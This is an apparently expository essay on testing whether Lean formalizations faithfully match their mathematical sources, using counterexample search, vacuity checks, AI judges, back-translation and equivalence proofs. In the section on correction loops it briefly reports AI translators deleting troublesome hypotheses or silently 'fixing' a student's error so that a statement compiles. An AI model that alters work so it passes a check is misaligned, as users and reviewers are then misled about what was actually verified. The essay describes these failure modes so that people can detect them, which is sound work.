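The least demanding test is to try small values. Ammanamanchi and colleagues built a counterexample checker for Lean that tries, for example, the integers from −10 to 10 and short lists.

A problem in FormalMATH, a benchmark of 5,560 problems, fails this test almost immediately. Let M be the set of numbers a² + 1 and N the set of numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive integers. The correct answer is that M is a subset of N, because substituting b = a + 2 into b² − 4b + 5 gives a² + 1. The Lean version uses natural numbers, where subtraction stops at 0. The number 2 is in M because a = 1 gives 2, and it should be in N because b = 3 gives 2, but Lean computes 9 − 12 as 0 and gets 5. Every element of N in the Lean version is at least 5, so 2 is a counterexample.

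Other counterexamples are simple, but testing a list of small values would not find them. In one olympiad problem, there are 997 points in the plane, the midpoint of every pair is coloured red, and the task is to prove that there are at least 1,991 red points. An early Lean version did not require the points to be distinct, and if all 997 are in the same place, there is only one red point.

Tools of this kind are older than AI provers. In *Nitpick*, Blanchette and Nipkow (2009) cited anecdotal evidence that most "theorems" people first give to a proof assistant are false, typically because of a typo or a missing assumption. Isabelle, another proof assistant, has two counterexample generators, Quickcheck and Nitpick. Quickcheck turns the statement into a program and runs it on test values. It is fast and reports only real counterexamples, but it needs a statement that a computer can evaluate.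 Nitpick translates the search for a counterexample into a logical formula and uses a SAT solver, a program that looks for a way to make such a formula true. It approximates infinite types, such as the natural numbers, by finite subsets, so it can miss counterexamples outside them (Blanchette and Nipkow, 2009). Lean's richer type system makes these techniques harder to adapt.

For formulas about real or complex numbers, a checker can sample points and compare the two sides numerically. Mei and Douglas (*Beyond LLM Judge*, 2026) did this while translating a reference library of mathematical functions into Lean, and also tried the method on existing collections. It flagged 76 of the textbook statements from Zhang and colleagues and 85 in ProofNet. All 161 either already had an "incorrect" label or had a defect that experts confirmed on review. In a third collection, 4 of 12 flags were false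 alarms, because the checker had matched Lean functions with the wrong numerical ones.

Many of the defects were in the source text. One textbook statement concerned a function f that is smooth in the complex sense near the unit disc, with f(0) ≠ 0. It claimed that a single constant C satisfies

|1 − (f(0) + f′(0)z + … + f⁽ᵐ⁾(0)zᵐ/m!) / f(0)| ≤ C|z|ᵐ⁺¹

for every m and every z in the disc. For f(z) = eᶻ and m = 1, the left side is |z|, which is larger than C|z|² when z is close enough to 0. The Lean translation was faithful, so comparing it with the text could not have revealed the error, and every AI judge that Mei and Douglas tried accepted it.

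Sampling can miss a formula that fails only at isolated points, and this checker does not handle limits or infinite sums.

### Looking for missing guards

Lean sets a/0 to 0, so a division in a theorem statement is safe only if something guarantees that the divisor is not zero. Flagging every division would produce too many warnings, so the checker by Ammanamanchi and colleagues first tries to prove b ≠ 0 for each division a/b. It tries three tactics: looking for the goal among the hypotheses, simplifying it, and deriving it by linear arithmetic. It issues a warning only if all three fail. If the statement assumes 0 < b, for example, a search for the text "b ≠ 0" finds nothing, but the arithmetic tactic succeeds. The checker treats a subtraction a − b of natural numbers in the same way, with the goal b ≤ a, and a logarithm log x with the goal 0 < x.

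The tactics prove about 60% of the guards that are present. They miss many of the others because the guard is inside another definition, such as a type of positive real numbers. AI models can filter out some of the resulting false alarms, but they also make mistakes. On 55 warnings that Ammanamanchi and colleagues had labelled by hand, GPT-5.2 missed about one in six of the real hazards. This is hard to reconcile with their report that filtering kept every confirmed error in ProverBench.

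### Deriving a contradiction from the hypotheses

One can test for vacuity by dropping the conclusion and using a prover to try to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses alone. The formal version of the problem about repeating sequences, whose translator forgot that zero is a period, fails this test. The problem comes from CombiBench, a collection of 100 combinatorics problems, and concerns an infinite word in the letters a and b that repeats with smallest period N, where N > 2ⁿ. A finite word U is "ubiquitous" if Ua, Ub, aU and bU all appear in the infinite word. The task is to prove that at least n ubiquitous words exist.

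An early Lean version expressed "smallest period" as `∀ N' < N, ¬Function.Periodic W N'`, where W is the word. Since N is larger than 2ⁿ, this hypothesis applies to N′ = 0, which gives a contradiction because every word trivially has period 0. A model could therefore prove the theorem in about ten lines without using the definition of a ubiquitous word. Requiring 0 < N′ < N fixes the statement.

A FormalMATH problem has a similar fault. Its hypothesis is that the terms a_d, summed over all divisors d of n, give 2ⁿ, and the goal is to prove that n divides a_n. The informal statement covers positive n, but the Lean version also includes n = 0. In Lean, 0 has no divisors, so the sum is 0 while 2⁰ is 1, and no sequence satisfies the hypothesis.

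Simple tactics can find contradictions like these, but finding others requires real mathematics. Mei and Douglas translated a result about the zeros of the Fresnel integral, a function used in optics. The source lists the zeros in one quadrant of the complex plane by increasing absolute value. The Lean version assumed that the list contained all of them and that their real parts increased. But zeros far from the origin lie close to the real axis, and a symmetry of the function pairs them with zeros close to the imaginary axis. The real parts can therefore be arbitrarily small, so no zero has the smallest real part and the assumed list cannot exist.

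All the AI judges accepted this statement, and its proof compiled. Mei and Douglas now test for such cases by replacing the conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and checking whether the same proof still compiles. If it does, the proof never depended on the conclusion, most likely because the hypotheses contradict each other. The test needs a finished proof, so it cannot screen a statement before the proof search.

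An example that satisfies every hypothesis shows that the hypotheses are consistent, which a failed search for a contradiction can't do. For the CombiBench problem with n = 1, the word aabaab… has smallest period 3 and should qualify. Anyone who tried to prove that it does in the early version would have been unable to get past N′ = 0.

### Proving the negation

A prover can also try to prove that the whole statement is false. This takes more computation than trying small values, but it can find counterexamples that are infinite or require a proof to verify. The maintainers of *Formal Conjectures* run AlphaProof on new submissions before accepting them, in addition to human review.

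A disproof of an open conjecture may be a discovery or a sign of a mistranslation into Lean, so somebody has to inspect it. Known special cases avoid this ambiguity. For example, mathematicians conjecture that Hadamard matrices, a type of square grid of 1s and −1s, exist in every size 4k, and they know this is true for every k up to 166. If a prover disproves one of these known cases, the Lean statement must be wrong. *Formal Conjectures* therefore includes solved variants alongside open problems.

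Failing to disprove a statement is weak evidence that it is true. In ten runs at each of two search budgets, AlphaProof disproved none of the 100 statements in one test set, although an audit found that four were unprovable as written.

A more ambitious version of the test is to ask a prover for something that should be out of reach. In *The LeBrun–Salamon Conjecture Is True in Dimensions up to 56*, Daura Serrano, Gohr and colleagues (2026) proved part of a conjecture that every curved space of a certain kind belongs to a known list, the Wolf spaces. Their Lean version assumes some published results, originally 48, as hypotheses. If any of these is false, the Lean theorem is vacuous. They had a GPT-6 Astra agent spend several hours trying either to refute one of the hypotheses or to prove the next case of the conjecture, which they believed was beyond their methods.

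The agent did not prove the next case, but it found two wrong hypotheses. One was a faithful translation of a false published claim, and the other did not match its source. Deriving a formal contradiction from them in Lean would not have been easy, so the agent's reading of the mathematics mattered as much as the proof search. The team corrected both and then proved most of the hypotheses in Lean, leaving at most 17 unproved.

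The theorem could still be vacuous in another way: the project adds about 500 definitions to Mathlib, and conceivably no space satisfies the ones in the theorem. Constructing a Wolf space in Lean would rule this out, but Daura Serrano and colleagues have not done so yet and describe their evidence against vacuity as indirect.

### Proving test lemmas about new definitions

A test lemma is a simple fact that should hold if a definition is right. The faulty definition of a polynomial with odd coefficients, from *Formal Conjectures*, shows how one works. Without its original name, the definition was:

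`def HasOddCoeffs (f : Polynomial ℤ) : Prop := ∀ i : ℕ, Odd (f.coeff i)`

An obvious test lemma is that x + 1 has odd coefficients. In Lean, every polynomial has a coefficient for each natural number i, and for x + 1 these are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, ... The lemma is false because it requires the coefficient at i = 2, which is 0, to be odd. The repair replaces `∀ i : ℕ` with `∀ i ≤ f.natDegree`, where `natDegree` is the highest power of x in `f`. For x + 1, this leaves only i = 0 and i = 1, where both coefficients are 1.

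The choice of test matters. The table adds another possible repair, which would require only the nonzero coefficients to be odd.

| Polynomial | Original: every i | Repair: i up to the degree | Alternative: nonzero coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| x + 1 | no | yes | yes |
| x + 2 | no | no | no |
| x² + 1 | no | no | yes |

Nothing satisfies the original definition, so a test that x + 2 does not qualify would have passed. A definition should therefore be tested on at least one example that should qualify and one that should not. Borderline examples are also useful. Only one of the two repairs accepts x² + 1, whose coefficient of x is 0, so the author has to find out which meaning the source intended before writing a test for it.

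*Formal Conjectures* contains 2,144 test statements and 608 statements that develop general properties of new definitions, together more than a third of the collection. About 98% of the test statements have proofs in the repository. Coverage is uneven. Including textbook results, the collection has 2,994 supporting statements, of which 1,455 are for integer sequences. The Erdős problems have only 654 supporting statements for 2,770 research statements.

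Formal definitions of integer sequences are easy to test because the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences lists each sequence's first terms. Tsoukalas and colleagues used Google's Gemini model to translate 492 open questions from the encyclopedia into Lean. Before attempting a question, AlphaProof Nexus had to prove that the formal definition produced the first few terms of the sequence. For example, the number of divisors of n, starting at n = 1, begins 1, 2, 2, 3. A translation that started at n = 0 would begin with 0 and fail the test.

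The agent produced 44 proofs that a manual review found to be new and correctly formalized. The review was still necessary because the test lemmas check only the first terms of the sequence, not the question about it. If a translator turned "infinitely many terms are prime" into "some term is prime", every test lemma would still pass, and the prover would only have to find one prime term.

### Being suspicious of short proofs

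A statement that is missing a requirement is often true and has satisfiable hypotheses, so neither a counterexample nor a contradiction will expose the error, but an unexpectedly easy proof may. If a prover needs only a few lines to settle a problem that has been open for decades, a reviewer should reread the statement. The reviewer can also check which hypotheses the proof uses. If it doesn't use a condition that experts consider essential, it probably proves a different theorem.

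Mei and Douglas automated part of this by testing whether Lean's simplest tactics can prove a statement. The test flagged 27 statements across ProofNet and the set from Zhang and colleagues, but 13 were false alarms. Some correct theorems follow directly from the definitions, especially in textbooks. A short proof is more suspicious when the problem is supposed to be hard.

### Errors that pass every test

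A consistent, plausible and non-trivial statement passes all these tests even if it is not the intended theorem. For example, suppose a formula holds for all complex numbers but the Lean version covers only positive real numbers. The Lean version has no counterexample, its hypotheses are satisfiable, and its proof may be long.

Such errors are common among those that testing misses. Searching for refutations and easy proofs could have exposed at most six of the 14 unfaithful statements in the audit of *Formal Conjectures*. Even when Mei and Douglas added AI comparisons of the Lean and English versions to their tests, 14 of the 153 ProofNet statements they accepted had been labelled incorrect.

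In one case from research, Ben Green's problem about two spaces of functions was stated and proved for real values, but Green had meant complex values. Nothing in the statement or its proof could have shown this.

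## Comparing a formal statement with the original text

Somebody has to compare the Lean statement with its source to find the errors that a prover misses. When a trusted Lean version exists, a program can try to prove that the statement is equivalent to it, but a newly translated statement usually has no trusted version.

Two methods can check a Lean statement against the original text. In back-translation, a model that has not seen the original translates the Lean statement into ordinary language, and a person or another model compares the translation with the original. In direct judging, a model reads both the original and the Lean statement and decides whether they agree.

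### The extreme value theorem in three versions

*The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) gives three Lean versions of the sentence "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum." A set of real numbers is compact if it is closed and bounded, such as the interval from 0 to 1. Each version takes a compact set K of real numbers and a function f that is continuous on K.

| Version | K must be nonempty | Conclusion | Status |
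|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | `∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x` | Faithful |
| B | no | `∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x` | False when K is empty |
| C | yes | `∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, f y ≤ f x` | Trivially true, since x can equal y |

Before a back-translation, the reviewer should remove the theorem's name and any comments, because the translator could infer the intended claim from a name like `extreme_value_theorem`. A careful back-translation of version C is "for every point y in K, there is a point x in K at which f is at least as large as at y". This differs from the original claim because x can change with y, so no single point has to be the maximum.

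A less careful translator sees a compact set, a continuous function and the inequality f(y) ≤ f(x), and writes "f attains its maximum on K", because that combination nearly always belongs to the extreme value theorem. The translation then matches the original text, and the error in the formal statement goes unnoticed.

Even a perfect translation of version B can mislead. Version B literally translates as "every continuous function on a compact set of real numbers attains its maximum", which is almost word for word the original because both leave out "nonempty". The translation of version A includes that condition, so someone who compared only the wording would prefer the false version B to the faithful version A. The comparison works only if the reader knows that mathematicians take the condition for granted.

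Both renderings also add the words "of real numbers" to the original. The theorem holds for compact sets in general, so version A is narrower than the sentence it translates. That is fine for a calculus course but not for a topology textbook.

A prover would have caught both faulty versions without any comparison, since the empty set refutes B and C has a one-line proof.

### Differences that disappear in prose

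Translating a Lean statement back into prose usually preserves a condition such as "nonempty" if the statement contains it, but readers can easily miss that it is absent. Only a stiff, literal translation preserves the order of quantifiers. Even a literal translation can lose Lean's arithmetic conventions, because prose uses the same symbols.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues give the example of finding the smallest integer n such that 1/2 < n/9, which is 5. The Lean version, `IsLeast {n | 1/2 < n/9} 5`, reads as "5 is the smallest n for which 1/2 < n/9", which matches the original problem. But Lean treats the numbers as natural numbers and rounds both fractions down, so 1/2 becomes 0 and the smallest n is 9. A back-translation reveals the error only if the translator has to state the type of every number and what each operation does, for example "n/9, rounded down".

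Mohammad and Sheikh measured such losses on more than 2,100 pairs of English and Lean statements. They made the unfaithful Lean statements by altering correct ones according to fixed rules, and set each method to reject about 3% of the faithful statements. Back-translation then caught 59% of the unfaithful statements and direct judging caught 63%. Both methods did worst on type errors, where back-translation caught 40% and direct judging 42%. For quantifier errors, the rates were 66% and 74%.

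### How accurate AI judges are

Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested direct judging on 92 problems from sources such as community error reports and corrected versions of benchmarks. They asked a model six separate questions about each problem, one for each type of error, for a total of 552 answers. GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning found 91% of the errors (recall), but only 24% of its "yes" answers were right (precision). Together with its overall accuracy of 55%, these figures imply that it found about 77 of 84 errors and raised about 240 false alarms.

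Many of the false alarms probably concerned statements that really were faulty, because a "yes" counted as wrong if the problem had an error of a different type. The model was much better at detecting missing conditions and wrong definitions than at detecting clear requirements that had been encoded incorrectly. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was about 0.5 for the first two kinds of error and about 0.15 for the third.

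Someone repairing a statement needs to know what is wrong with it. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *FORMALRX*, trained a small model, FormalRx-8B, to give a verdict, the type of error, its location and a corrected statement. They sort errors into 28 types in three groups:

- Semantic errors change the mathematical content, for example by weakening a quantifier, as in version C.
- Constraint errors misstate the conditions or the conclusion. The missing "nonempty" in version B is one.
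- Implementation errors come from Lean's own behaviour, such as rounding.

Each error gets exactly one type, and types that describe the mistake take priority over types that describe its location. For example, if a translator replaces "if and only if" with "implies" in a conclusion, the error counts as a misused connective rather than a faulty conclusion.

The model's F1 for verdicts was 0.88 on 7,030 test statements. A program that always answered "unfaithful" would have scored 0.86, because three quarters of the statements were unfaithful. The model missed 16% of the unfaithful statements and rejected about 18% of the faithful ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the same F1 without special training and was almost as good at locating and correcting errors. Training made a clear difference only in naming the type of error, where the trained model scored 0.71 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.48.

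FormalRx-8B did worse on naturally occurring errors. Its F1 fell to 0.60 on a set of expert-labelled benchmark statements, while GPT-5-mini reached 0.74. One likely reason is that the errors in its training data had been inserted by another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4. Wang, Huang and colleagues also trained a model on simple rule-made changes, and it caught only 5% of the errors that Claude had inserted. A model that learns to spot one kind of artificial error may not be as good at spotting other kinds, or real mistakes.

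The same caution applies to the rates that Mohammad and Sheikh measured on errors generated by rules. They also had two experts label 384 real AI translations. The AI judge's agreement with the experts was 0.58, compared with 0.81 between the two experts, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Scoring premises and conclusion separately

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSieve*, use a judge inside a larger system that looks for the first wrong step in a proof written in English. The system translates individual steps into Lean and tries to prove or refute them, but it uses the result only if the translation gets a high enough faithfulness score:

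score = √(P × C) × H

P is the average rating of the premises, and C is the average rating of the conclusion. H is the average of five overall ratings. These cover whether the Lean statement checks the same step as the original text, concerns the same objects, keeps the direction of implications and the order of quantifiers, keeps assumptions and conclusions in their places, and is a direct statement rather than a trivial one. All ratings run from 0 to 1.

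For version C of the extreme value theorem, a judge might rate the premises 1 and the conclusion 0.25, the value for a changed claim that uses related symbols. If two of the five overall ratings are 0 and the rest are 1, H is 0.6 and the score is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Version B omits one of three premises, so P is 2/3 and the score is about 0.82 if everything else matches. If the judge lists only the premises that the English sentence mentions, version B gets a perfect score. The system sets separate minimums for the conclusion, the direction and the logical roles, but not for the premises, so it may too readily accept a statement with a missing condition.

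Screening the translations greatly improved the system's results. On 350 olympiad-style proofs, GPT-5.4 judging directly found the first error or correctly passed the proof 72% of the time, and the full system did so 81% of the time. When Wang, Wu and colleagues loosened the faithfulness requirement, the full system's score fell to 71%, so proofs and refutations of unfaithful translations cancelled the entire benefit of using Lean.

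### Testing what a statement implies

Mohammad and Sheikh propose a third method, which tests a statement's consequences. A model uses the English text to write "probes", which are claims that a faithful formal version should imply, should not imply, or should follow from. Another model translates the probes into Lean, and simple proof tactics run for up to 30 seconds to try to settle each implication. In one case, the text said that a function continuous on a closed interval is uniformly continuous there, but the Lean version omitted the condition that the interval be closed. It therefore implied that 1/x is uniformly continuous between 0 and 1, which is false.

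This method caught 90% of the rule-made errors and again rejected 3% of the faithful statements. But its definition of faithfulness includes any Lean statement that Lean can prove equivalent to a version competent mathematicians would accept. Any two proved theorems are equivalent in this sense, because each can be proved without assuming the other, so the trivial version C would count as faithful. The probes can separate C from A only when the short proof search fails to prove the real theorem's consequences outright. Mohammad and Sheikh expect stronger proof tools to improve the method, but such tools could make it worse for true statements.

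The method also passed a false statement. The original statement was that a group homomorphism with a trivial kernel is injective, meaning that if only the identity maps to the identity, then no two elements map to the same element. The Lean version was about monoids, which are like groups but whose elements need not have inverses. That version is false. Adding the two numbers in a pair of natural numbers sends only (0, 0) to 0, but it sends both (1, 0) and (0, 1) to 1. Mohammad and Sheikh treat the mismatch as a difference of convention, though a separate check on the types flagged it.

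### Judges inside a correction loop

A translator that revises a statement until it compiles may delete the hypothesis that caused the error message. To prevent this, *Sage* adds a rater that lists the statement's missing, wrong and extra parts and proposes a repair. Revision stops when the statement compiles and the rater accepts it, or after a fixed number of rounds.

A different model then judged each translation four times, and the translation passed only if the judge accepted it every time. On 300 competition problems given without solutions, Sage passed on 50% of single attempts, compared with 27% for a model trained specially for translation. With four attempts per problem, Sage produced at least one passing translation for 73% of the problems, and the specially trained model did so for 42%. The single-attempt figure is the better guide for someone who will use one translation. Any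 mistakes by the judge affect both the single-attempt and four-attempt figures.

Detailed criticism seems to improve translations more than a bare verdict does. Wang, Huang and colleagues had a translator revise its work on 100 problems. The number of problems with at least one acceptable translation rose from 42 to 49 with FormalRx's diagnoses, but only to 44 with yes/no verdicts. Part of the difference may be that FormalRx sent more problems back for revision.

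A correction loop is risky when the original text may be wrong, because a faithful translation must keep any errors. The system in *LeanSide* sometimes fixed a student's mistake to make the Lean version compile, and it translated incorrect steps much less faithfully than correct ones.

LeanSide uses back-translation as a safeguard. When a student clicks on a step, it shows a plain-language version of the Lean code, with a green mark if that step was proved. But a student who wrote the wrong formula may not notice that the version on the screen differs slightly from their own, and may take the green mark as confirmation of what they wrote. It would be safer to let the model fix Lean syntax freely but require it to report any change to the mathematics.

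### When the same model translates and judges

A judge can catch only the errors it doesn't share with the translator. Suppose a model mistranslates 10% of statements, and an independent judge misses a fifth of those errors. Then 2% of all statements are wrong and accepted. Now suppose half the errors come from a misreading that the judge shares, such as taking Lean's natural numbers to start at 1. The judge misses all of those and a fifth of the rest, so the figure rises to 6%.

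Having the translator revise until the judge accepts makes this worse, because the loop removes only the errors the judge can detect. The loop's acceptance rate is then poor evidence of faithfulness, so it matters that Sage uses a different model for the final judgment.

Back-translation by the same model has a similar weakness. If the model mistakenly produced version C as a statement of the extreme value theorem, it may well translate version C back as that theorem. Starting a new conversation hides the original text from the model but does not change how it interprets Lean.

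FormalRx provides some indirect evidence. Claude Sonnet 4 caught 89% of the errors it had inserted into the test statements, and GPT-5.2 caught 90% of them. However, Claude had made those errors on purpose, and an accidental error may come from a misunderstanding that the model still has when it acts as the judge.

### Which method is worth its cost

In a pilot study, Mohammad and Sheikh found that 19% of a leading translator's statements in graduate-level analysis were unfaithful. The table applies their measured detection rates to 1,000 statements, 190 of which are unfaithful. Compute is shown as a multiple of the amount needed to compile a statement. The last row uses a version of the probe method that chooses its probes adaptively and needs less compute.

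| Method | Cost | Unfaithful statements caught | Faithful statements rejected | Unfaithful share of those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct judging | 2 | 120 | 24 | 8% |
| Back-translation | 4 | 112 | 24 | 9% |
| Probes | 8 | 170 | 25 | 2.5% |

Direct judging is the sensible first pass over a large collection, as long as someone reviews what it flags. In the 92-problem test, Gemini Flash without extended reasoning found 80% of the errors for only $0.48, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning found 87% for $13.71.

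As the translator improves, a larger share of the judge's rejections are wrong. If only 1% of the 1,000 statements were unfaithful, the same judge would catch about 6 of those 10 and wrongly reject about 30 faithful ones. Something like this happened in the textbook audit by Zhang and colleagues, where a closer review confirmed few of GPT-5.2's rejections. In such cases, a developer who automatically discards everything the judge rejects would mostly discard faithful statements.

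Back-translation costs more than direct judging and caught slightly fewer errors, but it produces a text that a mathematician who doesn't know Lean can read. It is most useful for a small number of statements whose subject the reader knows well. Probes are worth running on statements that many later proofs will use, though Mohammad and Sheikh recommend them for deciding what experts should review first, not for replacing the experts. For a single important theorem, all of these methods cost very little, so a reviewer can run every one, using different models for translating and judging, and then read the Lean statement as well.

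## Formalizing twice and proving the versions equivalent

A reviewer can also have two authors formalize the same text separately and compare the results. The authors can be people or AI systems, as long as neither sees the other's version. The comparison then goes as follows:

1. A prover assumes the first version and tries to derive the second from it.
2. The prover assumes the second version and tries to derive the first.
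3. If both attempts succeed, the versions agree and the reviewer keeps one of them.
4. If either attempt fails, a person compares both versions with the text.

If the prover can derive only one version from the other, the reviewer knows where to look. In the previous section's extreme value theorem, version A was faithful, version B omitted the condition that the set K is nonempty, and version C let the maximum point change with the point it is compared with. If the two versions are A and B, the prover can derive A from B, because B covers every set that A covers. It cannot derive B from A, so the reviewer knows that B is stronger and can check whether the text supports the stronger statement. If the two versions are A and C, the prover can derive C from A by using the same maximum point every time. It should fail to derive A from C, but a strong prover can prove the extreme value theorem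 without using C.

### Why the proof must be limited

An unrestricted prover can show that any two proved theorems are equivalent. *SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "5 is prime" and "the square root of 2 is irrational". Any two refutable statements are also equivalent, because each implies a contradiction, from which anything follows. A stronger prover can therefore prove more unrelated pairs equivalent.

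The problem is smaller for open conjectures, because deriving a faithful version from a trivially true one would require proving the conjecture. But it does arise for textbook theorems. Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol on 104 pairs of statements that they had judged non-equivalent. When they asked only for proofs that compile, the model proved both directions of the equivalence for 45 pairs.

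An equivalence test therefore has to limit the steps a proof may use. Lean's definitional equality holds when two expressions become identical after Lean unfolds definitions and computes. This is too strict for comparing translations because, for a natural number n, n + 0 is definitionally equal to n but 0 + n is not.

*Rethinking and Improving Autoformalization* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) loosened definitional equality to define BEq (Bidirectional Extended Definitional Equivalence). Statements P and Q are equivalent under BEq if a restricted set of proof steps can turn each into the other, up to definitional equality. To test one direction, the program assumes Q and runs `exact?`, a Lean command that looks for a fact that proves P immediately. If this fails, a language model writes several short proofs using only eleven of Lean's tactics (proof commands). These tactics can introduce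 a variable, rewrite with an equation or apply a known result, but they exclude Lean's more powerful automation. The proof must also mention Q.

One example is the theorem that every finite group with an even number of elements has an element, other than the identity, that is its own inverse. One version writes the condition as `Fintype.card G % 2 = 0` and the other as `Even (card G)`. A two-line proof derives the first version from the second. It converts the remainder condition into `Even (card G)` and then applies the second version, which is assumed, so all the group theory comes from that assumption.

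*Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking* (Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) replaced the language model with a fixed list of strategies, called BEq+, that runs on an ordinary processor. To prove one statement from the other, BEq+ first runs `exact?`, but allows it to use only the assumed statement, because otherwise unrelated true theorems could count as equivalent. If that fails, it tries to match the two conclusions and derive the assumed statement's hypotheses from the goal's. If that fails too, it tries to prove the assumed statement's conclusion as an intermediate fact and finish the proof from there.

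These limits don't always work, because the tactics that finish a BEq+ proof can sometimes prove an easy goal by themselves. Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues built 18 pairs in which one statement had an extra claim that was easy to prove, and BEq+ accepted all of them. They chose the pairs to expose this weakness, so the result isn't a typical error rate.

Their own relation, SemantEq, specifies which steps may lead from one statement to the other:

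- rearranging the logic;
- rewriting with an equation or an "if and only if" theorem from the library;
- changing variables;
- weakening the statement, for example by dropping part of its conclusion.

Any prover may write the proof, and a separate program then checks it for steps other than those allowed. The program rejected all 104 non-equivalent pairs and accepted 330 of 407 equivalent ones under the best of four prompts. BEq+ accepted 2 of the non-equivalent pairs and 245 of the equivalent ones. Because the check is separate from the prover, a stronger prover can find more genuine equivalences without changing the standard for accepting them.

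### Comparing syntax trees

Another approach needs no proof. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Tree Edit Distance (GTED)*, turn each statement into a tree, with operators at the branching points and variables and constants at the ends. They then find the cheapest series of edits that turns one tree into the other. If its cost is d and the trees have |T₁| and |T₂| nodes, then

similarity = 1 − d / max(|T₁|, |T₂|).

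GTED accepts a pair if the similarity is above a chosen threshold.

This similarity score can be a poor guide to meaning. Suppose each edit counts as 1. The tree for x + y has three nodes, and two must change to give y + x, so the similarity is only 1/3. Liu, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. The opposite error seems worse for a reviewer. Replacing ≤ with < changes one node, so two 20-node statements that differ only in that symbol have a similarity of 0.95, even if one is true and the other false. A later metric, *ASSESS* (2025), adds meaning-preserving transformations, which should help more with the first problem than with the second.

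Liu, Zhu and colleagues compared GTED and BEq with expert labels on machine translations that compiled. Precision is the share of translations accepted by the test that the experts also accepted, and recall is the share of correct translations that the test accepted.

| Test | miniF2F precision | miniF2F recall | ProofNet precision | ProofNet recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEq | 98% | 47% | 100% | 16% |
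| GTED | 89% | 58% | 76% | 63% |

BEq's high precision matters more than GTED's higher recall for deciding which statements can skip human review. BEq's one false acceptance was harmless. The experts rejected that translation, of a problem about leftover marbles, because it declared three variables that it never used. But BEq's recall varies a lot between samples. Liu, Zheng and colleagues had measured it at 73% on 200 other ProofNet translations.

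Checking for definitional equality led to a more serious mistake in the same comparison. One exercise is to prove that a particular polynomial has no nontrivial factors. The translator wrote `wilsons_poly` in place of the polynomial but never defined it, so Lean treated the name as an arbitrary polynomial. When Lean compared this version with the reference, it automatically filled in the right polynomial and found the two equal.

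### ProofNetVerif and wrong references

The largest test of these methods used ProofNetVerif, a set of 3,752 labelled machine translations, 1,142 of them faithful. Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues built it from ProofNet problems and included a reference Lean version for each translation. BEq+ had a precision of 98.0% and a recall of 48.3%, so acceptance is strong evidence that a translation is faithful, but rejection is only weak evidence that it is not.

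BEq+ is better at ranking translation systems than at measuring their accuracy. Its average scores had a 0.97 correlation with human scores but were much lower. In GPT-4o's best result, human reviewers accepted 45% of the translations, while BEq+ accepted 23%.

Some apparent misses were labelling errors. When Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues reviewed the test pairs, they changed 102 labels from equivalent to non-equivalent, and the recall of BEq+ on those pairs rose from 49% to 62%. People made the final decisions, but 88 of the 102 pairs came up for review because SemantEq's own programs had rejected them, so the review may have favoured such tests.

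Dai, Yan and Lin (2026), in *The Signal-Coverage Matrix*, studied false rejections by GTED by sorting translations of 186 problems according to whether each compiled and whether an AI judge, Claude Opus 4.7, found it equivalent to the reference. When a model translated in one attempt, 51% of the translations compiled and were judged equivalent, while GTED accepted 44%. When the model could revise after seeing Lean's error messages, the first figure rose to 70% but GTED's stayed at 44%. To make a statement compile, the model had often reordered or restructured it without changing its meaning. In one case, GTED gave a similarity of 0.14 to two versions that described the same type of function, one with an arrow and the other with "for all". The judge's verdicts are not expert labels, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

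Two of the problems had faulty references, even though they came from the corrected ProofNet#. One exercise is to prove that 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n is not an integer. The reference instead adds n copies of 1/(n + 2), which makes the statement false because the sum is 0, an integer, when n = 0. The other exercise is to prove that a polynomial p is a zero divisor if and only if some nonzero constant b satisfies b·p = 0. The reference replaces "p is a zero divisor" with "p divides 0", which is true of every polynomial. It therefore implies that such a b always exists, which is false for p = 1.

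When two authors formalize a text from scratch, neither version counts as the reference, so the reviewer should suspect both equally.

### When both versions are defensible

Versions can also disagree because the text allows more than one reading. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) tested AI systems on CLEVER, a collection of 161 small programming tasks. For each task, the system writes a formal specification from an English description and then tries to prove it equivalent to one written by a person. The best results came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.6. The table counts a task as a success if any of Claude's attempts succeeded.

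| Tasks | Arguably valid specification | Proved equivalent to the reference |
|---|---|---|
| All 161 | 159 (98.8%) | 67 (41.6%) |
| The 80 with a sound reference | 78 (97.5%) | 65 (81.3%) |

Faulty references explain most of the gap in the top row. Sosso and colleagues found faults in 80 reference specifications and in a helper definition for one more task, and CLEVER's authors accepted every finding. In 15 tasks, the reference used "P and Q" where it should have used "if P, then Q". A sorting specification with this fault might require both that the input has no duplicates and that the output is in order, which no program can satisfy when the input is [3, 1, 3].

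The gap in the bottom row comes from 13 tasks where Claude's specification and the reference both seemed defensible. They mostly disagreed about the edges of the permitted input, such as whether a specification should cover input that the description rules out. Sosso and colleagues asked Claude to write a specification for every reasonable reading of the tasks it had not yet matched. It produced 290 specifications for 105 tasks, but matches among the tasks with sound references rose only from 61 to 65. Whether a specification counts as "arguably valid" depends on the AI system's own judgment, which Sosso and colleagues then inspected, so the 98.8% is less certain than the number of proved equivalences.

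In cases like these, a person has to decide what the program should do, because reading the two versions more carefully will not settle it. The disagreement is still useful because it exposes a choice that a single author would have made without telling anyone.

CLEVER's equivalence theorem is also trivially true when no program can meet either specification, because it requires only that any program meet one specification on all inputs exactly when it meets the other on all inputs. Claude proved two such equivalences. Comparing the specifications separately for each program and input would fix this problem.

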